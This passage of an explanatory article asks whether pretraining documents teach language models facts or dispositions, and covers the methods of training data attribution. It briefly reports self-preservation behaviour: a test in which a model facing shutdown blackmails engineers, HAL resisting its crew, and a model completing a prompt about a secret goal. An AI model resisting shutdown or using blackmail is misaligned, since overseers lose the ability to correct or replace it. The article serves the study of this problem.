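# Do training documents teach language models facts or dispositions, and can data attribution tell them apart?

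## What it means for a document to teach a fact or a disposition

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a document, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the document. Chatbots and AI agents such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer as an assistant. Such a model learns a lot about the world from its training data. It also learns ways of behaving, such as a tone, a readiness to help with some requests and not others, and a rough order of priorities.

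Developers often cannot say which data produced which behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, a 2026 study of about 310,000 conversations, found that Claude's replies lean towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic does not yet know which properties of the training data cause this difference. Training data attribution is a family of methods meant to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. It helps to define the difference between a document that taught a fact and one that taught a way of behaving before asking whether these methods can tell them apart.

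### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining then continued the same next-token training on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. The result is a base model, which will continue any text in any voice and has no fixed role. Post-training turned these base models into assistants, using 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of replies, one better and one worse. Many commercial developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

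During pretraining and midtraining, the quantity that training reduces is the loss, which for a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This formula treats an encyclopedia entry and a quarrel on a web forum the same way, without marking tokens as information or conduct. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the two well takes different abilities. A model needs multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs some model of a man's motives to continue a story in which his former colleague wants a reference for the job he wants himself. Training on one objective therefore produces both knowledge and a range of ways that people and machines behave.

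### Facts, dispositions, personas and values

A fact here is a piece of information, true or false, that a model can state when asked. A disposition is a tendency to act, speak or judge in a certain way across many situations. The term comes from psychology, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) uses it as psychologists do, to mean the underlying tendencies that shape how people respond in social settings.

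A persona is a bundle of dispositions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona under this definition, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. The usual working definition of values comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), which counted 3,307 of them in Claude's conversations and defines them as normative considerations that a model's responses state or demonstrate.

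A model can state a value without acting on it, so distinguishing facts from dispositions takes two kinds of test. A knowledge question tests whether the model can state a document's content. A behaviour question puts the model in a situation and tests whether it acts or judges differently after training on the document. Questions that ask a model to describe its own conduct resemble behaviour questions, but they are knowledge questions because the answer is only a statement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* warns that the dispositions a model claims in a questionnaire may not carry over to what it does.

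Behaviour questions can mislead too. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the same outputs under a sample of conditions can come from different dispositions. In one test described in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has the means to blackmail them. Training on scenes much like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models did. The test alone would have suggested a disposition that the model lacked, or did not have in general.

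The distinction between facts and dispositions used here is between two tests, and it requires no particular theory of belief. On dispositionalist accounts of the mind, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to language agents, a belief is itself a set of dispositions. Someone who believes that the ferry is late, for example, is inclined to say so and to walk more slowly to the quay. If that is right, facts and dispositions do not differ in kind. The two tests still give different results in practice, however, and a developer who wants to know how a model will behave needs the result of the second one.

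### One news story and what a model might learn from it

A hypothetical newspaper story describes Marlin, an AI system that plans ferry timetables for a port. The port authority tells Marlin it will switch the system off on Friday and install a newer one. Marlin writes handover notes, points out two unfinished schedules and raises no objection. The story goes into a language model's pretraining data, perhaps along with many others like it.

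Afterwards the model may be able to report what Marlin did. A model can have this knowledge without acting on it. The same model can presumably also recount how the computer HAL 9000 resisted its crew.

At the other end, the model's own behavior may change. Suppose the finished assistant is handling a company's email and reads in a message that a replacement will take over tonight. It keeps working and does nothing to prevent the replacement. If it does this reliably in many settings, it has a disposition to accept shutdown. It could have this disposition even if it couldn't recall Marlin at all.

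An expectation about AI systems in general falls between a fact and a disposition. After training, the model gives a high probability to acceptance when asked to continue a new story about some other machine facing shutdown. People dispute whether this counts as knowledge or the beginnings of a disposition. The expectation is a generalisation about the world, so it can be true or false, and a knowledge question can test it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) note that people commonly think pretraining teaches facts and associations, not values, and that "powerful AIs are aligned" is itself a claim a model could learn in pretraining.

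This generalisation is unusual because it applies to the assistant itself. Learning that most people cross against the light does not by itself give a person the urge to do it. But a language model produces the assistant's words by predicting them. If the model represents the assistant as an AI system and gives a high probability to AI systems accepting shutdown, the assistant will probably accept shutdown, because its conduct consists of the words the model predicts, and no separate motive has to form first.

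In a base model, the expectation and the disposition are hard to tell apart even by measurement. Tice and colleagues tell their base models "You are an AI assistant", offer a choice between two actions, and describe the result as a measure of how the model predicts an AI assistant persona will behave. They call the underlying distribution over aligned and misaligned actions the alignment prior. Post-training can separate the two, since a model may come to predict that machines in general resist shutdown but that this assistant does not. The reverse also seems possible. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a larger model on the same kind of documents, the effect appeared in questions close to the documents and faded in chat and agent tests.

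### Pretraining for knowledge, post-training for manner

The superficial alignment hypothesis is one position on where dispositions come from. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here called post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Over 300 test prompts, human judges found its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%.

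The experiment came closest to teaching a disposition with the examples that showed the assistant declining a harmful request, which made up only 13 of the 1,000. The model then answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. So a few examples partly taught the model to respond safely, but less well when it had to judge the user's intent.

Later work has challenged the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance in mathematics, coding and other areas keeps rising with the number of post-training examples, following a power law, and that post-training can help a model take in new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification." *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what alignment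 adds and gave it to a base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but not for mathematics or truthful question answering. These results suggest that the hypothesis describes conduct better than competence, though refusing toxic requests is only a small part of conduct.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the quarrel to undefined terms, "knowledge" and "capabilities" among them, and offer a replacement. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use those weights:

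C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and applying the measure to dispositions is not straightforward. A short program might well get a base model to accept shutdown, and an equally short one might get it to resist. Low complexity in both directions would mean that the base model can produce either behaviour on request, but would leave open which one it produces unprompted.

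Evidence also suggests that post-training changes more than the format of a model's responses. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that reinforcement learning on scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, outside the domains used in training and under adversarial pressure. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' stances on contested questions such as immigration shifted during post-training.

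### Selection from a repertoire of characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, describe the language model as something like an author and the assistant as one of its characters. Pretraining gives the model a large repertoire of personas, from real people, from fiction and from accounts of AI systems. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The formal version in *The persona selection model* treats post-training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. If c is a candidate character and the training data consist of inputs xᵢ with replies yᵢ, the idea amounts to Bayes' rule:

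p(c | data) ∝ p(c) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, c).

Pretraining supplies the prior over characters, p(c). Each post-training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of those who would not. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation's context can shift which version of the Assistant appears. Post-training may also teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

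On this account, the Marlin story matters because post-training establishes early that the Assistant is an AI, and the model then draws on the AIs described in its training data. For example, Marks and colleagues started a reply from Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer. Marks and colleagues also say that fictional AIs are rarely comfortable with being turned off, and that developers should probably write AIs that are comfortable with it into pretraining data.

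Interpretability research partly supports the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits, using checkpoints from early in pretraining, and found that the same directions still steer the model after post-training. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. This is good evidence that a model's range of traits forms early, but weaker evidence about its dispositions, which depend mostly on how strong those traits are. A model with a faint tendency to resist shutdown and a model with a strong one may share the same direction.

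### Values from the pretraining data themselves

Other researchers go further and argue that pretraining data shape the assistant's values directly. Tice and colleagues dispute the assumption that pretraining produces a neutral base for later training to shape. They say models learn "not just facts about AI" from the data but expectations about behaviour, which they then fulfil. Anthropic reached a related conclusion about its own models in *Teaching Claude why*. It had considered whether post-training was accidentally rewarding the blackmail, or whether the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. It now thinks the second explanation is largely responsible.

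In the most ambitious version, Minder and colleagues had a language model write short first-person reflections, guided by a written constitution, and inserted these into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They argue that the original text of each such document teaches what the world is like, while the reflection teaches what the assistant values. They conclude that it is difficult to add deep values to a model after pretraining. The Marlin story by itself only reports someone else's disposition. If it included a reflection of this kind ("I would want to hand over cleanly as well"), the document would demonstrate the disposition itself.

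This position shares a good deal with persona selection, which Minder and colleagues take as their starting point. In their own experiments, the benefit shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the persona from pretraining, so selection was still necessary. They disagree with persona selection about how much selection can do. They deny that a few vivid examples late in training are as good as examples throughout training, which would follow if any character in the repertoire served equally well once post-training had picked it.

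Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how hard it can be to separate the effects of documents from those of later fine-tuning. They trained two copies of a base model on documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently, one set by affordability and the other by American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper goods in other fields, and the second to favour pro-American positions. The documents and conversations together had more effect than either alone.

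### What each view predicts

The obvious experiment is to train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data include a few thousand stories like Marlin's, and to give both the same post-training. Everyone expects the models to answer the knowledge question differently, since a model that never read about Marlin cannot say what Marlin did. The views differ on whether the models will also answer the behaviour question differently. The entries for superficial alignment extend that hypothesis to a kind of conduct that Zhou and colleagues did not test.

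| View | Stories removed: the assistant's conduct | Stories added: the assistant's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial alignment | Unchanged, as long as post-training is the same | Unchanged; the model only knows more about shutdowns |
| Persona selection | Shifts towards resistance where post-training left the matter open | Shifts towards acceptance, and less so the more post-training covers shutdown |
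| Direct shaping of values | Less accepting, and post-training makes up only part of the loss | More accepting, even after post-training and in situations it never covered |

Persona selection gives the least simple prediction, because the effect of the added stories on behaviour depends on what post-training covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repertoire holds accepting and resisting AI characters at even odds, and the stories raise the odds of an accepting character to three to one. If post-training consists of help with recipes and code, both sorts of character would give the same replies, so the odds don't change and the assistant accepts shutdown 75% of the time with the stories and 50% without. If post-training also includes shutdown scenes that favour the accepting characters by twenty to one, the figures become 98% and 95%. The stories shift the prior equally in both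 cases, but in the second a behaviour question would barely detect the shift. A null result after thorough post-training therefore does not count against persona selection, while a large gap that remains after such post-training would favour direct shaping.

The effect of removing documents is also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because it depends on which documents remain. If a developer deletes only the stories in which an AI accepts being shut down, the remaining stories about shutdown are ones like HAL's, in which the AI resists. If the developer deletes every text about AI, the assistant's character will be based on human characters instead, and few of them face death calmly.

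Researchers have run experiments of this kind, but each pretraining run in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though the models were well behind the frontier. Repeating that for every suspect document would take too much computing, so most attribution work tries to use an existing model to estimate what retraining would have shown.

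## How attribution scores are computed

Attribution starts from the question of how a model would behave if its developer had left one document out of the training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that document, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model to a corpus of 365 million web passages. Testing every passage by leave-one-out retraining would have taken 365 million more pretraining runs.

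### The influence formula

Influence functions get around retraining by asking about a very small change in a document's weight. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n documents. Now give one document z a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

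With ε = 0 this is the original model, and with ε = −1/n the document drops out altogether. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This describes how the parameters move. To get from parameters to behaviour, a researcher chooses a target function f(θ), a number that measures the behaviour of interest, and applies the chain rule with ε = −1/n:

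f(θ without z) − f(θ*) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. If f is the model's loss on a particular answer, a positive score means that the document supported that answer, so removing the document would make the answer less likely.

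The score has three factors. One is the document's gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), which has one entry for each parameter. It points in the direction that makes the document harder to predict, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. A document that the finished model predicts easily has a small gradient, even if the model learned a lot from it early in training.

The inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the training data. In directions of high curvature, moving the parameters raises the average loss steeply because it increases the loss on many other documents. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks movement in those directions and enlarges it in directions that the other documents barely constrain. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this as favouring influence specific to one concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

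The last factor, ∇f(θ*), shows which parameter changes would alter the behaviour. The score is large when the document shifts the parameters in a direction that affects the behaviour.

### Facts and traits differ only in the target function

The formula does not label documents as factual or behaviours as traits. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that measures of influence generally do not depend on which target function, f, the researcher picks. The same calculation can therefore give two scores to the story about Marlin, the ferry-timetabling system that accepts being switched off. For the fact, f could be the model's loss on the correct answer to "What did Marlin do when the port authority announced the switch-off?" For the disposition, the prompt could be a scene in which an assistant handling a company's email learns that a replacement takes over tonight,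 and f could be the log-probability of a reply that blocks the replacement minus that of a reply that carries on working. Both quantities fall as the model learns the lesson, so a positive score means support in both cases. The target could also be the model's position along a persona vector, the activation direction for a trait.

A single scene is a poor target for measuring a disposition, because the score might reflect the vocabulary of office email more than shutdown. Averaging f over several hundred varied scenes helps and adds little computation, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

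Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, write the separation between documents and targets as a product of matrices. For k targets and n documents, the table of all scores is

Y = VᵀJ,

where V holds the gradients of the k targets and J records how each document's weight moves the final parameters. J is the same for every target. It follows that two targets whose gradients point the same way rank all documents identically, however different the questions look to a reader. Attribution can separate a fact from a disposition only to the extent that they depend on different parameter changes. If a model's own response to shutdown draws on the same parameters as its predictions about other AI systems, as the persona selection account would suggest, the two rankings should overlap, and the overlap would be a finding about the model.

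### Four ways to compute the score

The Hessian is the main obstacle. It has one row and one column per parameter, so for an 8-billion-parameter model it would have more than 10¹⁹ entries. The main methods differ mostly in how they handle its size.

**Gradient similarity** ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is the dot product of the document's gradient and the target's gradient, or the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn, an older related method, sums these products over several checkpoints saved during training, weighted by the learning rate. The version that Sindlinger and colleagues tested uses only the final checkpoint. It needs one gradient per document and no curvature estimate, so it takes far less computation than the other methods.

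**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature and approximates it layer by layer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They first replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters, and the damping term λI makes the matrix invertible. They then assume that layers don't interact, and approximate each layer's block of the matrix using two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. Finally, the eigenvalue correction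 re-estimates the curvature along each axis of this approximation from data.

The older iterative method could need thousands of steps, each taking about as much compute as a gradient. EK-FAC matched its accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. Even with EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues covered only the multilayer perceptron layers and could search only part of the pretraining corpus.

**TrackStar**, the method of Chang and colleagues, compresses the gradients so that it can search everything. For a document or a query z it computes

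G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V),

scales the result to length 1, and scores a document by its dot product with the query. V is the optimiser's running estimate of how large each parameter's squared gradient usually is, and dividing by its root stops a few outlying parameters from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. R is an estimate of curvature in the compressed space. Each document's compressed gradient needs computing only once and then serves every later query, although the index for the whole corpus took up 87 terabytes.

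To test whether these corrections help, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the target answer. With passages chosen by plain dot product, the probability rose by 0.35% on average. Scaling to unit length raised the gain to 0.65%, and the full method raised it to 0.90%. These results suggest that the corrections help find passages that would change the finished model, but they are weaker evidence about which passages shaped it during training.

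Two of TrackStar's corrections can complicate comparisons between facts and dispositions. The first scales gradients to unit length, which removes the size of the effect, so the score measures how well a document's gradient aligns with the query's rather than how much the document would change the answer. The second uses R, which mixes curvature from the training documents with curvature from the queries, with 90% or more of the weight on the queries in the published experiments. Running knowledge questions and behaviour questions as separate batches would therefore change the curvature estimate as well as the target. Estimating R once from both sets of questions would avoid this.

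**MAGIC** (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one differentiable function from document weights to the final measurement, and computes its exact derivative. It therefore doesn't need a Hessian evaluated at a minimum of the loss. Training runs forwards as usual. The algorithm then goes back through the run from the last step to the first, reloading the model's state and the batch of documents at each step. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each document's weight would have changed the update, and how that would have affected the final measurement. A document's score is the sum of these effects over all steps.

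The usual test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model without each of many random subsets of the data, then take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the method orders the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the instruction data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and another gradient method, TRAK, did no better than chance. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored about 0.25.

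MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each target, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute needed for large sets of queries by measuring well-chosen combinations of them and estimating the rest, so far on models of up to 92 million parameters. This is less of a problem when comparing a fact with a disposition, because an average over many scenes counts as one target, so two backward passes would be enough.

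| Method | Curvature | Main cost | Language models in the work described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | One gradient per document | GPT-2-sized models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | Estimated from compressed gradients of documents and queries | One pass over the corpus and a very large index | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens of pretraining |
| EK-FAC | Estimated layer by layer | Estimating curvature, then new gradients for each batch of queries | 52 billion parameters, part of the pretraining corpus |
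| MAGIC | Follows from the training run itself | Three to five training runs per target | 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning only |

### A toy case

The choice among these methods can change what a document appears mainly to teach. In an example with invented numbers, a model has two parameters. The curvature is 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second, so the rest of the data constrain the first parameter four times as strongly. A document has the gradient (1, 0.2). The target's gradient is (1, 0) for a fact and (0.1, 1) for a trait.

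Plain gradient similarity gives the fact a score of 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.0 and the trait a score of 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. Accounting for curvature first divides the components of the document's gradient by 2 and 0.5, giving (0.5, 0.4). The fact then scores 0.5 and the trait 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45.

| Calculation | Fact | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Curvature | 0.50 | 0.45 |
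| Curvature with damping of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Curvature, all vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the document appears to be mainly about a fact and to touch on a trait only incidentally. In the second row, it appears to teach both about equally. Damping moves the second result towards the first, and with enough damping the two rows give the same ratio. Damping is partly a numerical convenience, so it is uncomfortable that it can determine whether the document appears to teach mainly a fact or both.

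The fact and trait scores in a row also have no common unit. If the researcher measured the trait on a scale twice as long, its score with curvature would be 0.9 and the trait would appear to dominate. A raw comparison between the two scores therefore means little, even with perfect curvature. Researchers can instead compare how a document ranks among other documents on each target.

Attribution methods also disagree in practice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data. Agreement between methods that use different kinds of information was low and varied with the task. Sindlinger and colleagues found that a version of K-FAC did best on four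 grammatical patterns, while TrackStar did best on facts. A method that is better at finding one type of content would bias any conclusion about which type a document teaches.

### Where scores and retraining diverge

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, and that there was only one. Neither is true of a language model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the resulting gap between scores and retraining into five parts:

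- The formula describes retraining that starts from the finished model, whereas real retraining starts afresh.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model by training it for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The method solves the equation with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

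The first three account for most of the gap. The other two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. What they approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, the solution of

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ D(outputs of θ on zᵢ, outputs of θˢ on zᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

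where θˢ are the final parameters and D measures how far the outputs have moved. In words: start from the finished model, make document z slightly more or less likely, and otherwise change the model's outputs and parameters as little as possible.

Bae and colleagues argue that this local question may be good enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples. It is less clearly suited to tracing where a disposition came from. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of the model's representations. If early stories about machines lead a model to form a category of AI systems that accept shutdown, and later training builds on that category, studying small changes to the finished model may reveal little about how the category arose. An isolated fact learned late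 in training is an easier case. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it.

#### Following the training run

Methods that trace the training run, such as MAGIC, do not assume that training has reached a minimum, but they have other problems. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared scores with the effect of replaying training without a given example at a given step. Most earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, but almost all modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's update separately. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. For a 1-billion-parameter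 Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error came mostly from the straight-line approximation and grew with the learning rate and the number of steps between the example and the end of training.

This is a problem for pretraining because the runs are long. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic and applied MAGIC to the complete run. For an 86-million-parameter model, the calculation overflowed and nearly 45% of the scores had no finite value. Clipping the values fixed the overflow, but the scores still predicted the results of retraining barely better than chance, at 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds. Over windows of 100 training steps in a larger model, MAGIC reached between 0.86 and 0.99.

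These results are compatible with the near-perfect ones from Ilyas and Engstrom, who studied short training runs and removed only small amounts of data. Their method also requires a training process that responds smoothly to changes in the data. On present evidence, MAGIC is a strong tool for fine-tuning and perhaps for part of midtraining, but it hasn't been shown to work over a full pretraining run.

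#### Random seeds

Training a model twice on the same data, with a different random initialisation or document order, gives two different models with different attribution scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the order of the data changed. In one case, an example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came late. Lee and colleagues found that the ranking of individual blocks of text in one run barely predicted the ranking in another, with correlations no higher than 0.09.

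Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Someone investigating why a particular model misbehaved needs scores for that training run, and Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed for this reason. A developer choosing documents for the next model needs to know what the documents do on average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. This also matters to a developer, because a group of documents might make extreme versions of a trait more common without changing its average level.

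#### Groups of documents

The formula predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores, but this sum can be badly wrong. If two articles report that Marlin wrote handover notes, removing either may change nothing, while removing both erases the fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured a related problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents were responsible. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and TRAK's fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

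Attribution can rank a correct document low, partly because a long document's score mixes a few relevant tokens with many irrelevant ones. The usual loss also gives almost no gradient to tokens the model already predicts confidently, including those that state the fact. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove this effect, one correct document moved from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first place.

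The arithmetic experiments show how far a sum of scores can mislead. Worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of text blocks as in the data overall, and their average score was near zero. Adding up the scores would suggest that the model could do without them. But when Lee and colleagues deleted all worked examples from a further stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, against 148 after a random deletion of the same size. (The worked examples also shared the format of the test, which makes the effect larger.)

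Dispositions are especially vulnerable to this problem because they probably depend on thousands of documents that each contribute a little. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares linear estimates for groups with the full nonlinear response. The arithmetic study offers some reassurance, because the differences between families of documents carried over from one seed to another, although the rankings of single blocks did not.

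#### Post-training

Grosse and colleagues took some of their queries from a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence on pretrained models, and they leave an analysis combining pretraining and fine-tuning to future work. Reinforcement learning adds another complication because the model trains on answers it generates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that changing one training example can therefore change the later data, an effect that a formula for a fixed dataset leaves out.

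### A test to tell facts from dispositions

To deal with these problems, a test of whether documents teach a fact or a disposition needs knowledge questions and behaviour questions on the same topic, documents that differ in one respect at a time, and retraining to check the scores.

The questions should come in pairs of answers that differ only in the point at issue. Sindlinger and colleagues score each document on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, and subtract:

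ΔI(z) = I(z, correct) − I(z, incorrect).

Features that the two sentences share, such as topic and style, largely cancel out. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant documents. In the shutdown case, the knowledge pair would be "Marlin wrote handover notes" and "Marlin locked the engineers out". The behaviour pair would be two equally long and polite replies by the assistant in the email scene, only one of which blocks the replacement.

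The control documents need the same care. The table lists four versions of a training document and the expected score for each. A positive score means that the version supports acceptance of shutdown.

| Document | Knowledge question about Marlin | Behaviour question |
|---|---|---|
| Marlin accepts being switched off | Positive | Positive only if such stories teach a disposition |
| Marlin resists being switched off | Negative | Negative only if such stories teach a disposition |
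| A hospital's lift-control system accepts being switched off | Near zero | Positive only if such stories teach a disposition |
| Marlin plans timetables, with no mention of a switch-off | Near zero | Near zero |

The third document is the most informative because it contains nothing about Marlin. If it scores as high as the first on the behaviour question, its score cannot come from Marlin's name or from ferries. If it scores no higher than the fourth, the first document's apparent effect on behaviour may come only from shared vocabulary.

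Control documents also solve the problem of units. For each target f, a researcher can express a document's score as its distance from the controls:

s_f(z) = (I_f(z) − mean score of controls) / standard deviation of controls.

Doubling the scale of f now makes no difference. The toy document scored 0.50 for the fact and 0.45 for the trait. Suppose the controls average 0.48 for the fact, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.05 for the trait, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The document is then one standard deviation above the controls for the fact and eight above for the trait. Although its raw scores were nearly equal, it differs from similar documents mainly in its score for the trait.

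The next step is to validate the scores by retraining, as Sindlinger and colleagues do. They train one model on the full data and another on the same data after removing every document with a chosen property, and keep only the questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. They then test whether the scores find the removed documents. For dispositions, the comparison should cover whole groups of documents and several seeds, because scores are least reliable for single documents and single runs. Both models should answer questions about knowledge and about behaviour, so that the comparison can detect a change in knowledge without a change in behaviour.

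Researchers can also rewrite influential examples instead of deleting them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates have often corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data, and compares these interventions with rewriting the same examples. Rewriting the ending of the Marlin stories so that Marlin resists would keep the ferries, the port authority and the amount of text about AI constant, whereas deleting the stories changes all of these at once.

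Isolating the source of a behaviour is hard even in a well-designed experiment. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, accuracy on 601 facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Only 52 of the facts met their criterion for being present in the full model but absent from the filtered one. The models could evidently produce many of the answers without those sentences. A disposition such as accepting shutdown has no pair of names to search for, so a filter is likely to miss even more of what supports it. If the model's behaviour stayed the same after filtering, that would not prove that the removed documents had no effect on it.

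## What attribution finds behind facts and worked procedures

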